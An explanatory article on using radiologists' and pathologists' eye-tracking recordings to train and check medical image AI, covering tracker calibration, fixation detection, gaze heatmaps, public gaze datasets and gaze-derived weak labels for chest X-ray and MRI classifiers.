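# Expert eye-tracking as supervision for AI in radiology and pathology

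## How experts read medical images and what an eye tracker records

Radiologists and pathologists diagnose disease by looking at images, and an eye tracker can record where they look. Psychologists have studied such recordings for about five decades, mostly to learn how doctors find or miss abnormalities. More recently, AI researchers have begun to use such recordings to train models that read medical images and to check whether those models rely on the parts of an image that an expert would examine.

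When a radiologist opens a chest X-ray, the whole image fits on the screen, and her eyes jump from place to place across it, pausing after each jump. People make about four such jumps a second, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019). Most of her pauses fall on the lungs. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 22 radiology studies and found that experts' eyes usually reached an abnormality on a chest X-ray in about three seconds. The radiologist dictates her report while she looks. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recorded five radiologists doing this and found that gaze on an abnormality peaked about 2.5 seconds before the radiologist named it.

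Pathologists read whole-slide images, which are digital scans of tissue on glass. These often have billions of pixels, too many to fit on a screen at full resolution. The pathologist starts from an overview, zooms in until cells become visible, drags the tissue sideways, then zooms out and in again elsewhere. The pathologist's eyes may stay on one spot of the monitor while the tissue slides past. *PathoGaze1.0* (Thai, Li and colleagues, 2025) recorded 11 pathologists as they searched lymph nodes for spread of breast cancer, where a deposit can be a fraction of a millimetre across. Their 1,140 readings average about 59 seconds and 150 pauses of the eye each. By comparison, most readings in two public chest X-ray collections end within about 50 pauses, according to *Modeling radiologists’ cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin*. The pathologists moved around the slides in quite different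 ways. One located a suspicious region in seven screen views without using high magnification, while another went through 175 views of a different slide.

### What the tracker measures

A screen-based eye tracker sits under the monitor, shines invisible infrared light at the reader's eyes and films them with a camera. The light makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the centre of the pupil shifts relative to that reflection, and the tracker computes the direction of gaze from the shift (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*).

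Calibration ties that shift to a place on the screen. The reader looks at dots in known positions (nine for Thai and colleagues, thirteen for Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues), and the software records how the eye appears for each dot and interpolates between them. The result is never exact. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used a research-grade tracker that took 1,000 readings a second and recalibrated it every 25 cases in the main phase of their work. Their average error was 0.44 degrees of visual angle, and at their viewing distance one degree covers a little over a centimetre of screen. Thai and colleagues had pathologists sit as they do at work, with no chin rest, which made the tracking less accurate. The average error was 1.07 degrees in their first experiment and 1.88 in their second, and it exceeded two degrees in five sessions. Drift on that scale leaves the number and length of the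 pauses usable but makes their locations less reliable, so it is harder to tell which cells a pathologist was looking at.

An eye tracker records a long list of positions and times, which software then divides into events. A saccade is a rapid jump, during which the eye takes in no visual information. Fixations are the pauses between saccades, usually a few tenths of a second long, when the eye takes in detail. *New approaches to the analysis of eye movement behaviour across expertise* (Crowe, Gilchrist and Kent, 2018) used a typical rule, under which the software marks a saccade whenever the eye moves faster than 30 degrees a second or accelerates sharply enough. The cut-offs are conventions and vary between studies. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues set theirs at 35 degrees a second, and some researchers also ignore pauses shorter than about a tenth of a second. Two laboratories could therefore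 count somewhat different numbers of fixations in the same recording.

A scanpath is the ordered sequence of fixations a reader makes on one image. Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest on a region. A radiologist may dwell on a shadow because she has recognised it or because she cannot make it out. In one chest X-ray study that Brunyé and colleagues describe, readers spent more total time looking at false alarms than at real abnormalities.

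For slides, a gaze position is of little use without the viewport, which is the part of the slide shown on the screen at a given moment and magnification. The viewing software can log the viewport without an eye tracker. In *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images*, a web-based viewer stored the position, zoom level and time of every viewport as 32 pathologists made 1,073 interpretations.

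### A quick impression, then a closer look

Only the fovea, a small central region of the eye, resolves fine detail, so a reader must choose where to point it. Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, cite reports that experts examine only 15 to 20% of an image with the fovea.

The usual explanation of how experts read medical images is the global-focal account. In this account, an expert first uses peripheral vision to form an impression of the whole image and compares it with a stored sense of what normal and abnormal images look like. Places that do not fit stand out. The expert moves the fovea to one of them to inspect it in detail, then either forms a new overall impression or stops if there is enough evidence for a diagnosis. Versions of the account differ on whether the global stage happens only at the start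 or continues while the eyes move. All of them imply that beginners, who lack the stored patterns, have to find abnormalities by slow local search.

The best evidence for this fast first look comes from images shown too briefly for the eyes to move. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists classified about 70% of chest X-rays correctly after seeing them for 200 milliseconds, compared with near-perfect performance when they had unlimited time. Pathologists can do something similar with longer looks. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* describes an experiment in which experts viewed ten slides for two seconds each and got 85% right, while novices got 38%. But readers of intermediate skill got 87%, so a fast, accurate first look is not enough to distinguish experts.

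The results of one experiment went against this account. The experimenters flashed a medical image for a quarter of a second, then let people search it only through a small window that followed their gaze. If experts use the first glimpse to guide their search, the flash should have helped them, but it improved nobody's accuracy and in some cases reduced it. Sheridan and Reingold reply that the global impression probably keeps working throughout a reading, in which case the small window blocked the process being tested. That may well be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and it makes the account harder to refute. Another possible explanation for why experts' eyes reach a lesion so fast is that experts know where lesions tend to be.

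The differences between experts and novices are on firmer ground than the theory. In the studies that van der Gijp and colleagues reviewed, novices typically took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long over an image. Untrained observers spent much of their time on the heart, which is conspicuous on a chest X-ray but rarely gives a radiologist much to report apart from its size. Novice pathologists likewise fixated more on eye-catching but irrelevant tissue, and returned to it nearly three times as often as experts did. (That last result comes from a pilot, *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, with only seven pathologists.)

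Other differences depend on the type of image, so "expert-like" gaze has no single meaning across medical imaging. Experts cover less of a chest X-ray than novices, but on chest CT, where the reader scrolls through a stack of cross-sections, the better readers covered more. *The Effect of Experience on Visual Search Patterns in Retinal Imaging Analysis* also reports wider coverage, with shorter jumps, among more experienced readers.

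Experts seem to look at images in a similar order on average, but without following a fixed route. Radiologists learn checklists for chest X-rays that run from the airways through the lungs and heart to the diaphragm and any tubes or devices. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, found consistent inspection patterns when five radiologists read the same 41 cases. Crowe and colleagues had 35 people look at brain scans, and the seven experts' scanpaths were more alike than those of the novices or medical students. But Wu and Wolfe point out that scanpaths tend to differ substantially each time someone views an image, and Thai and colleagues show the same pathologist taking a different path over the same slide a year later.

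Copying an expert's eye movements may not help a beginner. Van der Gijp and colleagues found only one trial of teaching search strategies in their review. Novices who learned to view chest X-rays systematically became more systematic but not more accurate, and those who learned to cover the whole image did worse than a group who learned a non-systematic approach. The reviewers suspect that experts' knowledge guides their search, and that the eye movements are of little use without that knowledge. A model trained to imitate gaze could have the same problem.

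### How a model learns from labels

The usual image model is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers that turns an image's pixels into a score for each disease. To train one, researchers collect images with labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network scores an image, a formula turns the gap between score and label into a penalty, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the penalty. A common formula is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the label is pneumonia, a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11. After many rounds over many thousands of images, the scores match the labels fairly well.

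Such a label applies to the whole image and doesn't show where the pneumonia is, so the network has to learn which region is relevant. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) argue in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* that this limits how good the network can get. Researchers accept this because whole-image labels are easy to obtain. Software can extract them from the reports that radiologists have already written, whereas someone qualified has to draw outlines of the disease. In ChestX-ray14, a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays, only 880 images have boxes around the abnormalities.

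One expert's reading does not always settle what an image shows. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that a panel of radiologists may have to establish the truth about an image, but that radiologists are busy and hard to recruit, and that it is surprisingly hard to get a group to agree that even a "normal" chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious. In REFLACX, agreement among five chest radiologists was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.55 on whether the heart's outline was enlarged and 0.21 on whether the lung showed ground-glass opacity, a faint haze. When two of them both reported consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), the ellipses they drew around it shared on average 37% of their combined area.

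A network that isn't shown where the evidence is in an image may learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose most of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital whose X-rays carry a distinctive marker in the corner. The network can reduce its penalty by responding to the marker. It will then do well on test images from the same source but badly at a hospital that uses a different marker.

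To catch this sort of thing, researchers look at a model attention map, which shows the image regions that seem to drive the model's output. Some networks use attention weights, numbers that set how much each patch of the image contributes to the next step of the calculation, and researchers can lay those weights over the image. With other networks, they work backwards from the output to estimate which regions raised the score. Either way, the map is an estimate. A bright patch over the left lung suggests that the left lung affected the score, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the feature a radiologist would have noticed there.

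### Skill that experts cannot put into words

Labels also leave out most of how an expert reached the answer, and asking the expert does not always help. Thai and colleagues asked their pathologists to type a short rationale for each diagnosis, then dropped the request from their second experiment because the notes were too brief to be useful. Some of that brevity surely came from busy people typing as little as possible, but some may reflect tacit expertise, skill that an expert uses but cannot fully put into words.

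Wu and Wolfe describe evidence that radiologists can sometimes tell that a mammogram is abnormal without being able to say where. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists could tell abnormal from normal at better than chance, but when they had to mark the most suspicious spot, their marks were no better than random. They also beat chance with images of the other breast, the one without overt signs of cancer. Brennan and colleagues repeated the experiment with mammograms taken three years before any overt sign appeared, and the radiologists again beat chance. Since these images had no visible lesion, the radiologists seem to have responded to something about the texture of the tissue.

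Eye tracking appeals to people who study expertise partly because it does not depend on what experts can report, and people are poor at reporting where they have looked. In a study by Wolfe's laboratory, volunteers viewed a picture of a scene for three seconds and then tried to click on the places where they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. But eye tracking cannot capture everything an expert perceives. In the mammogram experiments, the shortest flashes left no time for an eye movement, so the radiologists' sense that something was wrong could not have left a scanpath. Gaze does reflect some skill, enough for software to tell experienced readers from less experienced ones, but an expert can also know things that her gaze does not reveal.

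Researchers use these recordings in three ways. The first is as labels. Karargyris and colleagues propose treating the places a radiologist looks at while reporting a finding as an approximate outline of it. She doesn't have to draw anything extra, but the method fails if she never looked at the lesion, glanced at it too briefly, or studied it and dismissed it. The second use is to guide a model's attention during training, for instance by adding a penalty when the model's attention map departs from the expert's gaze. Lee and colleagues go further and train a chest X-ray model on the order in which experts look at places as well as the places themselves. The third use is to check a trained model by comparing its attention map with a map of expert gaze, to see whether it relies on the regions that experts examine.

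## From raw gaze to a training signal

Before training a model on gaze data, or comparing a model's attention with it, researchers calibrate the eye tracker, group its raw readings into fixations and convert those fixations from screen positions to image positions. They then usually blur the fixations into a gaze heatmap, an image-sized map of where the reader looked and for how long. Choices at each step affect what a model can learn.

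### The processing chain

*The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults that a recording can have. Inaccuracy is the offset between the recorded gaze position and the true one. Imprecision is the scatter among repeated readings while the eye holds still. Data loss is the share of expected readings that never arrive, for instance because the person blinked. Averaging many readings reduces the scatter but not the offset, which shifts them all the same way. The video-based trackers in these researchers' laboratory are off by about 0.5 degrees, and any tracker's offset also depends on the lighting, the chair, the task and the person.

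In the main phase of REFLACX, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues accepted an eye-tracker calibration only if the average error was under 0.6 degrees and the largest was under 1.5 degrees. Sometimes this took more than five retries, and radiologists who wore bifocals were often hard to calibrate. They also discarded recordings in which the tracker lost the eye for more than three seconds at a stretch or more than 15% of the time. In two cases, the tracker had detected the radiologist's glasses instead of her eyes.

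The next step is to find the fixations. Instead of the speed rule described earlier, software can look for runs of readings that stay close together. *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* gives a common measure of how spread out a run is:

$$D = (\max x - \min x) + (\max y - \min y)$$

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical gaze positions in a short run of readings. The run counts as a fixation if D stays under a limit, typically 0.5 to 1 degree, for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. If a radiologist's gaze spans 0.5 degrees horizontally and 0.3 degrees vertically over 150 milliseconds, D is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 degrees. With a minimum of 100 milliseconds, this run is a fixation if the limit is 1 degree but not if it is 0.5 degrees.

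*Detecting gaze shifts of moving observers in dynamic environments* warns that a threshold tuned for some people or conditions may not suit others. Differences in data quality can also look like differences between people. Niehorster and colleagues give the example of infants, whose recordings tend to be noisier than older children's, so an apparent change in fixation length with age may come entirely from data quality. Comparing trainees at one hospital with specialists at another would have the same weakness if each group used a different tracker.

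The next step is to locate each fixation on the image. If image columns a to b fill screen columns s to t, a fixation at screen column x belongs at image column a + (b − a)(x − s)/(t − s). For example, if a radiologist has zoomed in so that image columns 1,000 to 1,500 fill screen columns 500 to 1,500, a fixation at screen column 900 belongs at image column 1,200. Zooming in makes the recording more exact, because the same error on the screen covers less of the image. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues made this conversion possible by logging which part of the X-ray was visible at the start of every fixation. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* that errors in matching gaze to the image can cancel the benefit of gaze or even make training worse.

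The last step turns a set of points into a smooth map. For fixations 1 to n, the usual formula is

$$H(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-f_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where p is a pixel, $f_i$ is the position of fixation i, $d_i$ is its duration and σ sets the width of the blur. Each fixation becomes a round hill centred on the spot where the eye rested, and the map is the sum of the hills. A fixation of 600 milliseconds makes a hill three times as high as one of 200 milliseconds. At a distance of σ from the centre the hill has fallen to 61% of its height, and at 2σ to 14%. Researchers often then divide the whole map by its highest value, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

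Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues set σ to one degree of visual angle to represent measurement uncertainty. *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), a set of gaze recordings on chest X-rays, used 25 pixels. A width in pixels is simpler to program, but the visual angle it covers depends on the screen and the viewing distance.

### How exact a heatmap can be

At a viewing distance of 65 cm, one degree of visual angle covers about 11 mm of screen, or about 49 pixels on a 27-inch monitor with 2,560 by 1,440 pixels. A chest X-ray covering 43 cm of the patient from top to bottom would be about 34 cm tall if it filled the height of this monitor. A small lung nodule, 10 mm across, would then be about 8 mm or 34 pixels wide on the screen.

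The average calibration error in REFLACX, 0.44 degrees, is 21 pixels, which is more than the nodule's radius. A radiologist could be looking at the middle of the nodule while the recording puts her gaze just outside it. The 1.88-degree error in the second PathoGaze1.0 experiment would be 92 pixels at the same scale, nearly three nodule widths. Karargyris and colleagues checked their tracker by inserting a white dot among the X-rays 59 times. On their coarser screen, the recorded position was off by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 vertically. The vertical error is about 1.4 degrees.

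In *GazeXPErT*, Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured the error on real lesions. Their readers selected each suspected tumour by looking at it and pressing a key. In the quarter of a second before the key press, the recorded gaze was on average 1.18 degrees from the lesion's centre. The scatter was only 0.31 degrees, so most of the error came from an offset. Some of the error didn't come from the tracker, since a reader can select a lesion without looking at its exact centre. But in later tests of ways to correct the gaze position, the last raw gaze reading before selection fell on the lesion only 6% of the time.

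Blurring spreads the signal further. With σ at one degree, a single fixation on the nodule in the example makes a hill about 115 pixels wide at half its height, more than three times the width of the nodule. Only about 6% of its total weight would lie inside the nodule, even if the recorded position were perfect. A narrower blur would look sharper but would imply more precision than the tracker has. The fovea covers about two degrees, according to *Introducing the kollaR package*, so even a perfect tracker could not show which of several details around the point of gaze a reader is attending to.

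Gaze can therefore indicate a zone of the lung much more reliably than it can outline a small nodule. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tested how well their heatmaps located abnormalities by correlating them with ellipses that the radiologists had drawn around those abnormalities. Across 96 X-rays, the correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. An average heatmap of all the readings, shifted to fit each patient's lungs and heart, scored 0.33. So most of the match came from where radiologists look on any chest X-ray, and the gaze on that particular patient added a small amount.

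### What each form keeps

A heatmap of a whole reading shows where the reader looked and for how long, but not in what order. Three 200-millisecond glances at the same spot look the same on the map as one 600-millisecond stare. The map also combines the gaze for every finding. Researchers can recover some of the lost information by making several maps per reading. Karargyris and colleagues made a series of maps over the course of each reading, and *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* uses the timing of the dictation to make a separate map for each finding.

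A binary mask is made by applying a cut-off to a gaze heatmap, so that pixels above it count as viewed and pixels below it as not viewed. EG-ViT, an image classifier covered in a review by Duan and colleagues, uses gaze masks to focus the model on the regions that radiologists looked at. A mask is easy to apply, but it treats long and brief looks alike if both exceed the cut-off, and a high cut-off can remove brief fixations. If the longest fixation lasted 600 milliseconds and the cut-off is half the maximum, an isolated fixation of 200 milliseconds disappears, even though an expert may need no longer than that to recognise an obvious abnormality.

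Summary statistics go further and drop the image, reducing a reading to a few numbers, such as the count of fixations, the total viewing time or the average length of a saccade. These numbers can't be used to teach a model where to look, but they can still carry information about the diagnosis. In the EGD-CXR dataset from Karargyris and colleagues, the radiologist made more fixations on X-rays from patients with pneumonia or heart failure than on normal ones.

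An ordered sequence, which lists the position and duration of each fixation, keeps the most information. Researchers can compute any of the other forms from it, but they can't reconstruct the sequence from those forms. But sequences vary in length and can be very long, so researchers often shorten them. *Modeling radiologists’ cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin* capped its X-ray sequences at 50 fixations. Pham, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *CT-ScanGaze*, recorded an average of 543 fixations per CT scan, with a maximum of 2,708, and used a simplification algorithm to reduce the average to 222.

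Even a full sequence does not show why the eye moved. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025) labelled the same existing chest X-ray recordings with the reader's intention in three ways, each derived from a different assumption about how radiologists search. The first assumed that they work through a checklist, looking for one finding at a time, the second that they keep all the findings in mind at once, and the third that they begin with an overview and then narrow down.

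### The two chest X-ray collections

Much of the work on chest X-rays uses EGD-CXR and REFLACX, which both draw their images from the same public hospital archive, MIMIC-CXR.

EGD-CXR contains 1,083 X-rays, split equally between normal cases, pneumonia and heart failure. One radiologist with more than five years' experience read them all in the spring of 2020, in sessions of up to 30 images, and dictated a free-text report for each. The disease labels come from the diagnosis the hospital recorded when the patient left the emergency department. Because that diagnosis also reflects blood tests and bedside examination, the labels are more trustworthy than labels from the X-ray report alone, but some of the evidence behind them may not be visible in the image.

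REFLACX has 3,032 recordings of radiologists reading 2,616 X-rays. The five radiologists could zoom, drag the image and adjust its contrast as they dictated. Software transcribed the speech and timestamped each word, so researchers can match what a radiologist said with where she was looking. After each dictation, the radiologist chose labels from a list, drew an ellipse around each abnormality and rated her certainty. The ellipses are for checking the gaze data, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues would leave them out of any larger collection because they take too long to draw.

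### Why scrolling makes it harder

A chest X-ray is a flat image, so two coordinates are enough to locate the reader's gaze. The CT scans in CT-ScanGaze have about 145 cross-sectional slices each, and as the reader scrolls, the same point on the screen can show lung and, a few seconds later, liver. Each gaze position therefore also needs a slice number.

Pham and colleagues filmed the screen at 25 frames a second while two radiologists read 909 scans. Text-recognition software then extracted the slice number from the corner of each frame, and people corrected any errors. Wu and colleagues instead wrote their own viewing program, which logged the slice, the contrast and the type of scan with each of the eye tracker's 60 readings a second.

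Even with a perfect log, fixations are hard to interpret. A radiologist can hold her eyes still while examining a dozen slices as they scroll past, and software that uses only screen positions will record one fixation. She may also scroll back and forth through the same lesion several times. Wu and colleagues describe the question of which stretch of gaze belongs to a given lesion as unresolved, since a reader can pass through a slice without paying attention to the lesion on it.

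The gaze signal is also sparse. The median reading in GazeXPErT lasted 191 seconds, enough for about 11,500 gaze samples, while a single slice has more than 262,000 pixels and each scan covers the whole body. The published gaze volumes count the samples that landed in each voxel, without blurring, so almost every voxel is empty. Pham and colleagues were also short of scans, so before training on their 909 CTs, they converted about 3,000 chest X-ray gaze recordings into artificial CT recordings. Because an X-ray gives no depth, they had to place every fixation halfway between the patient's front and back.

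GazeXPErT covers combined PET/CT scans. PET shows where cells take up a radioactive form of sugar, as many tumours do, and CT shows the anatomy. Six trainees and seven specialists took part, and one trainee and one specialist read each of the 346 scans. The readers knew the patient's age, sex and type of cancer, and had to mark every lesion with high uptake. When a reader looked at a lesion and pressed a key, the program proposed a box around it. The reader then accepted the box as certain or uncertain, rejected it or resized it.

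The key press replaces dictation here, and it has an advantage over speech because it marks a moment when the reader had clearly recognised the lesion, which looking alone doesn't prove. But readers selected the lesion with their eyes, so their gaze just before each key press is partly pointing and may differ from how they would look at the same lesion in ordinary work. Readers also spent less than 8% of their time looking at tumours, so a heatmap of a whole reading mostly shows the search through the rest of the body.

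Even here the two readers, a trainee and a specialist, often disagreed. Of all the lesions that either reader marked, both marked 67%. Almost all of the disputed lesions were small, most of them under a centimetre, and gaze position is least helpful for determining what a reader saw when lesions are that small.

### Few readers, in unusual conditions

The available collections have either many images or many readers per image.

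| Dataset | Readers | Images | Readers per image | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGD-CXR, Karargyris and colleagues | 1 | 1,083 chest X-rays | 1 | Dictated reports |
| REFLACX, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues | 5 | 2,616 chest X-rays | 1 for most, up to 5 for 109 | Dictated reports, ellipses |
| CT-ScanGaze, Pham and colleagues | 2 | 909 CT scans | 1 | Dictated reports |
| GazeXPErT, Wu and colleagues | 13 | 346 PET/CT scans | 2 | Key presses, lesion boxes |
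| GazeVaLM, Wong and colleagues | 16 | 60 chest X-rays, half of them AI-generated | 16 | Diagnoses, real-or-fake judgements |

Studies in this field commonly use few readers. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies, at least 11 of which relied on a single expert. When only one person has read each image, the data can't separate the image's effect on gaze from that person's habits.

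New papers often reuse gaze recordings from the same few radiologists. The digital gaze twin combines EGD-CXR and REFLACX, which together cover six radiologists. Lee and colleagues trained their 2026 chest X-ray model on 2,442 REFLACX recordings and tested it on another 590 from the same five radiologists. A good score on that test cannot show that the model would match the gaze of a radiologist outside the group.

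How readers look at an image also depends heavily on the task they are given. Wong and colleagues showed radiologists the same 60 X-rays twice. The first time, the radiologists described what was wrong with the patient, and made an average of 75.5 fixations over 26.5 seconds. About ten days later, they judged whether each image was real or AI-generated, and made an average of 26.8 fixations over 8.9 seconds. Some of the drop could come from having seen the images before, but memory alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The average fixation lasted about 273 milliseconds in both tasks, so the radiologists seem to have looked at each spot in much the same way but stopped sooner.

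Withholding clinical information also affects the reading. Karargyris and colleagues told their radiologist only that the patients came from an emergency department, because they wanted a reading based on the image alone. He mentioned pneumonia and heart failure much less often than the original hospital reports did, but described visible signs, such as cloudy areas in the lung, about as consistently. His gaze records a search for signs, made without knowing the symptoms that would have suggested which disease to suspect.

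The laboratory changes behaviour in smaller ways. The REFLACX radiologists had to keep their heads within a small area, so they could not lean in. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues think the radiologists probably zoomed more than usual to make up for it, and the radiologists said they tired faster. Several of them normally fill in report templates and had to switch to free dictation. The EGD-CXR radiologist could not adjust the contrast, because the eye-tracking software didn't support the hospital's image format. Each REFLACX reading used a single screen showing one frontal X-ray, whereas a radiologist at work often has a side view and the patient's earlier X-rays for comparison.

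## Gaze in place of hand-made labels

Experts label medical images mainly by naming the disease, marking where it is or tracing its outline. Naming a disease can take a second, while tracing an outline can take more than a minute. Researchers have tried to get all three kinds of label from eye-tracking recordings. These are weak labels, meaning guesses from indirect evidence that take little effort to produce but are sometimes wrong. They are useful if a model can learn enough from a large number of them to make up for the errors.

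### Labels from scanning behaviour

A radiologist who notices something suspicious tends to stop and examine it. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2021), in *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, used this tendency to guess from a gaze recording alone whether an image was abnormal. They treated each image as a grid of patches and computed four statistics:

- Time on maximum patch is the longest time the reader spent on any one patch.
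- Diffusivity is the longest time spent on any small neighbourhood, averaged over adjacent patches. Despite the name, a high value means that the gaze was concentrated.
- Unique visits is the number of different patches the reader looked at.
- Time spent is the total time on the image.

Diffusivity separated normal from abnormal images nearly twice as well as the next best statistic. Readers also visited fewer patches on abnormal images.

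Saab and colleagues explain these differences with a model of search from neuroscience. Each region i of the image has a reward $Q_i$, which stands for how informative it is to look there. The probability that a given look lands on region i, out of p regions, is

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{e^{Q_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}e^{Q_k}}$$

Now suppose that every normal region has reward $Q_{no}$, every abnormal region has a higher reward $Q_{ab}$, and a fraction s of the regions is abnormal. The chance that a look lands on one particular abnormal region is then

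$$\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{e^{Q_{ab}-Q_{no}}}{s\,e^{Q_{ab}-Q_{no}}+(1-s)}$$

With 100 regions, a reader who looked at random would look at any given region 1% of the time. If $e^{Q_{ab}-Q_{no}}$ is 4, the chance of looking at a given abnormal region rises to 3.5% when five regions are abnormal, but only to 1.6% when fifty are. So gaze should give the clearest signal when the abnormality is small and strongly attracts the eye. The model is crude because it treats each look as independent of earlier ones.

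The next step turns the statistics into a label. Saab and colleagues took a small set of images with known labels and fitted two bell curves to each statistic, one for abnormal images and one for normal images. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of disease for a new recording:

$$P(\text{disease}\mid h_1,\dots,h_m)=\frac{\pi\prod_j p(h_j\mid\text{disease})}{\pi\prod_j p(h_j\mid\text{disease})+(1-\pi)\prod_j p(h_j\mid\text{no disease})}$$

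Here π is the share of images that show the disease, $h_j$ is the value of statistic j, and $p(h_j\mid\cdot)$ is the height of the matching bell curve at that value.

This example uses invented numbers and only two statistics. Suppose that 20% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. On those X-rays, the radiologist's longest stay in one neighbourhood averages 3 seconds, and the radiologist visits 20 patches on average. On the rest, the averages are 1.5 seconds and 25 patches. The standard deviations are 1 second and 5 patches in both groups. In a new recording, the longest stay is 3 seconds and the radiologist visits 20 patches. At those values, the bell curves for pneumothorax have heights of 0.399 and 0.080, and the curves for no pneumothorax have heights of 0.130 and 0.048. Multiplying each pair of heights by the group's share of X-rays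 gives 0.2 × 0.399 × 0.080 = 0.0064 for pneumothorax and 0.8 × 0.130 × 0.048 = 0.0050 for no pneumothorax. The probability of pneumothorax is 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.0050), or 0.56. If the cut-off is 0.5, the X-ray gets the label "pneumothorax".

This calculation assumes that the statistics are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, which can't be quite right, because the longest stay on one patch and the longest stay in one neighbourhood measure nearly the same thing. If the patch statistic favoured pneumothorax as strongly as the neighbourhood statistic does in this example, including it would raise the probability from 0.56 to 0.80 with hardly any new evidence. Saab and colleagues chose the cut-off by testing on images with known labels, which should correct for some of this double counting.

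They then trained an ordinary image network on the gaze labels. The network takes only images as input, so using it doesn't require an eye tracker. On three tasks, they compared it with the same network trained on hand labels. The scores below are AUROCs, the percent chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Task | Images for training and tuning | Hand labels | Gaze labels | Hand labels plus gaze |
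|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax on chest X-rays | 1,170 | 81.5 | 76.6 | 83.0 |
| Any abnormality on chest X-rays (EGD-CXR) | 867 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Spread of cancer on brain MRI slices | 2,794 | 78.4 | 72.9 | 80.8 |

Networks trained on gaze labels scored within five AUROC points of those trained on hand labels on both X-ray tasks and within 5.5 on MRI. That is close for labels that don't directly state what the reader thought. But AUROC understates how much worse the gaze-label network did on pneumothorax. When Saab and colleagues set both networks to catch just over half of the cases, 58.5% of the X-rays flagged by the hand-label network showed a pneumothorax, compared with 46.4% for the gaze-label network. The gaze-label network needed about twice as many training images to match the hand-label network on this task.

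On pneumothorax, the gaze-label network caught more of the small abnormalities than the hand-label network but missed more of the large ones. Saab and colleagues suggest that a reader examines a small pneumothorax for longer, which makes it easier to identify from gaze. A large one is obvious at a glance, so the recording may look much like that of a normal X-ray. Small pneumothoraces are harder to detect in practice, so gaze labels might usefully supplement hand labels.

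On MRI, the gaze labels had an AUROC of 93 against the true labels, but the network trained on them reached only 72.9. Training on hand labels gave only 78.4, so the images, which came from just 16 cases, probably limited performance. For pneumothorax, the gaze labels had an AUROC of only 80. This difference fits the search model, because the brain tumours took up less of the image and attracted the eye more strongly, although two tasks are too few to test it. The MRI slices were read by the researchers, who had been trained by a radiologist, rather than by practising radiologists.

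Gaze labels would have saved very little time in these experiments. For the two tasks that Saab and colleagues recorded themselves, the reader labelled each image by hand with a single key press. Gaze labels would save time where experts read images without recording their conclusions in a usable form. Software can often extract labels from written reports, but someone has to build it for each language and task. Gaze labels also need work for each task, because the bell curves require some labelled images from that task. A radiologist looking only for pneumothorax can stop once she finds one, whereas the EGD-CXR radiologist, who had to report everything, made more fixations on diseased X-rays. Bell curves from one of these tasks would probably mislabel images from the other.

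#### Adding gaze to hand labels

The last column of the table comes from a method that uses both kinds of information. The network has to predict the hand label and, as a side task, the gaze statistics. Both predictions start from the same internal description of the image, $f_\theta(x_i)$, so learning to predict gaze can improve the description that the diagnosis depends on. For n images and m statistics, the training program minimises

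$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_0\big(A_0f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\ell_j\big(A_jf_\theta(x_i),h_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

$\ell_0$ is the usual penalty for errors in predicting the label $y_i$. Each $\ell_j$ is a penalty for errors in predicting the gaze statistic $h_{ij}$, weighted by $\alpha_j$. The A terms are small final layers, one for each prediction. Of these, only $A_0$ is needed after training.

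The gains were 1.5 points on pneumothorax, 2.4 on MRI and 0.5 on general abnormalities, though the last is well within the noise. They depended on which statistic the model predicted. On MRI, the whole gain came from predicting diffusivity, while predicting the time spent lowered the score by 4.9 points. The table uses the most helpful statistic for each task, so it may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

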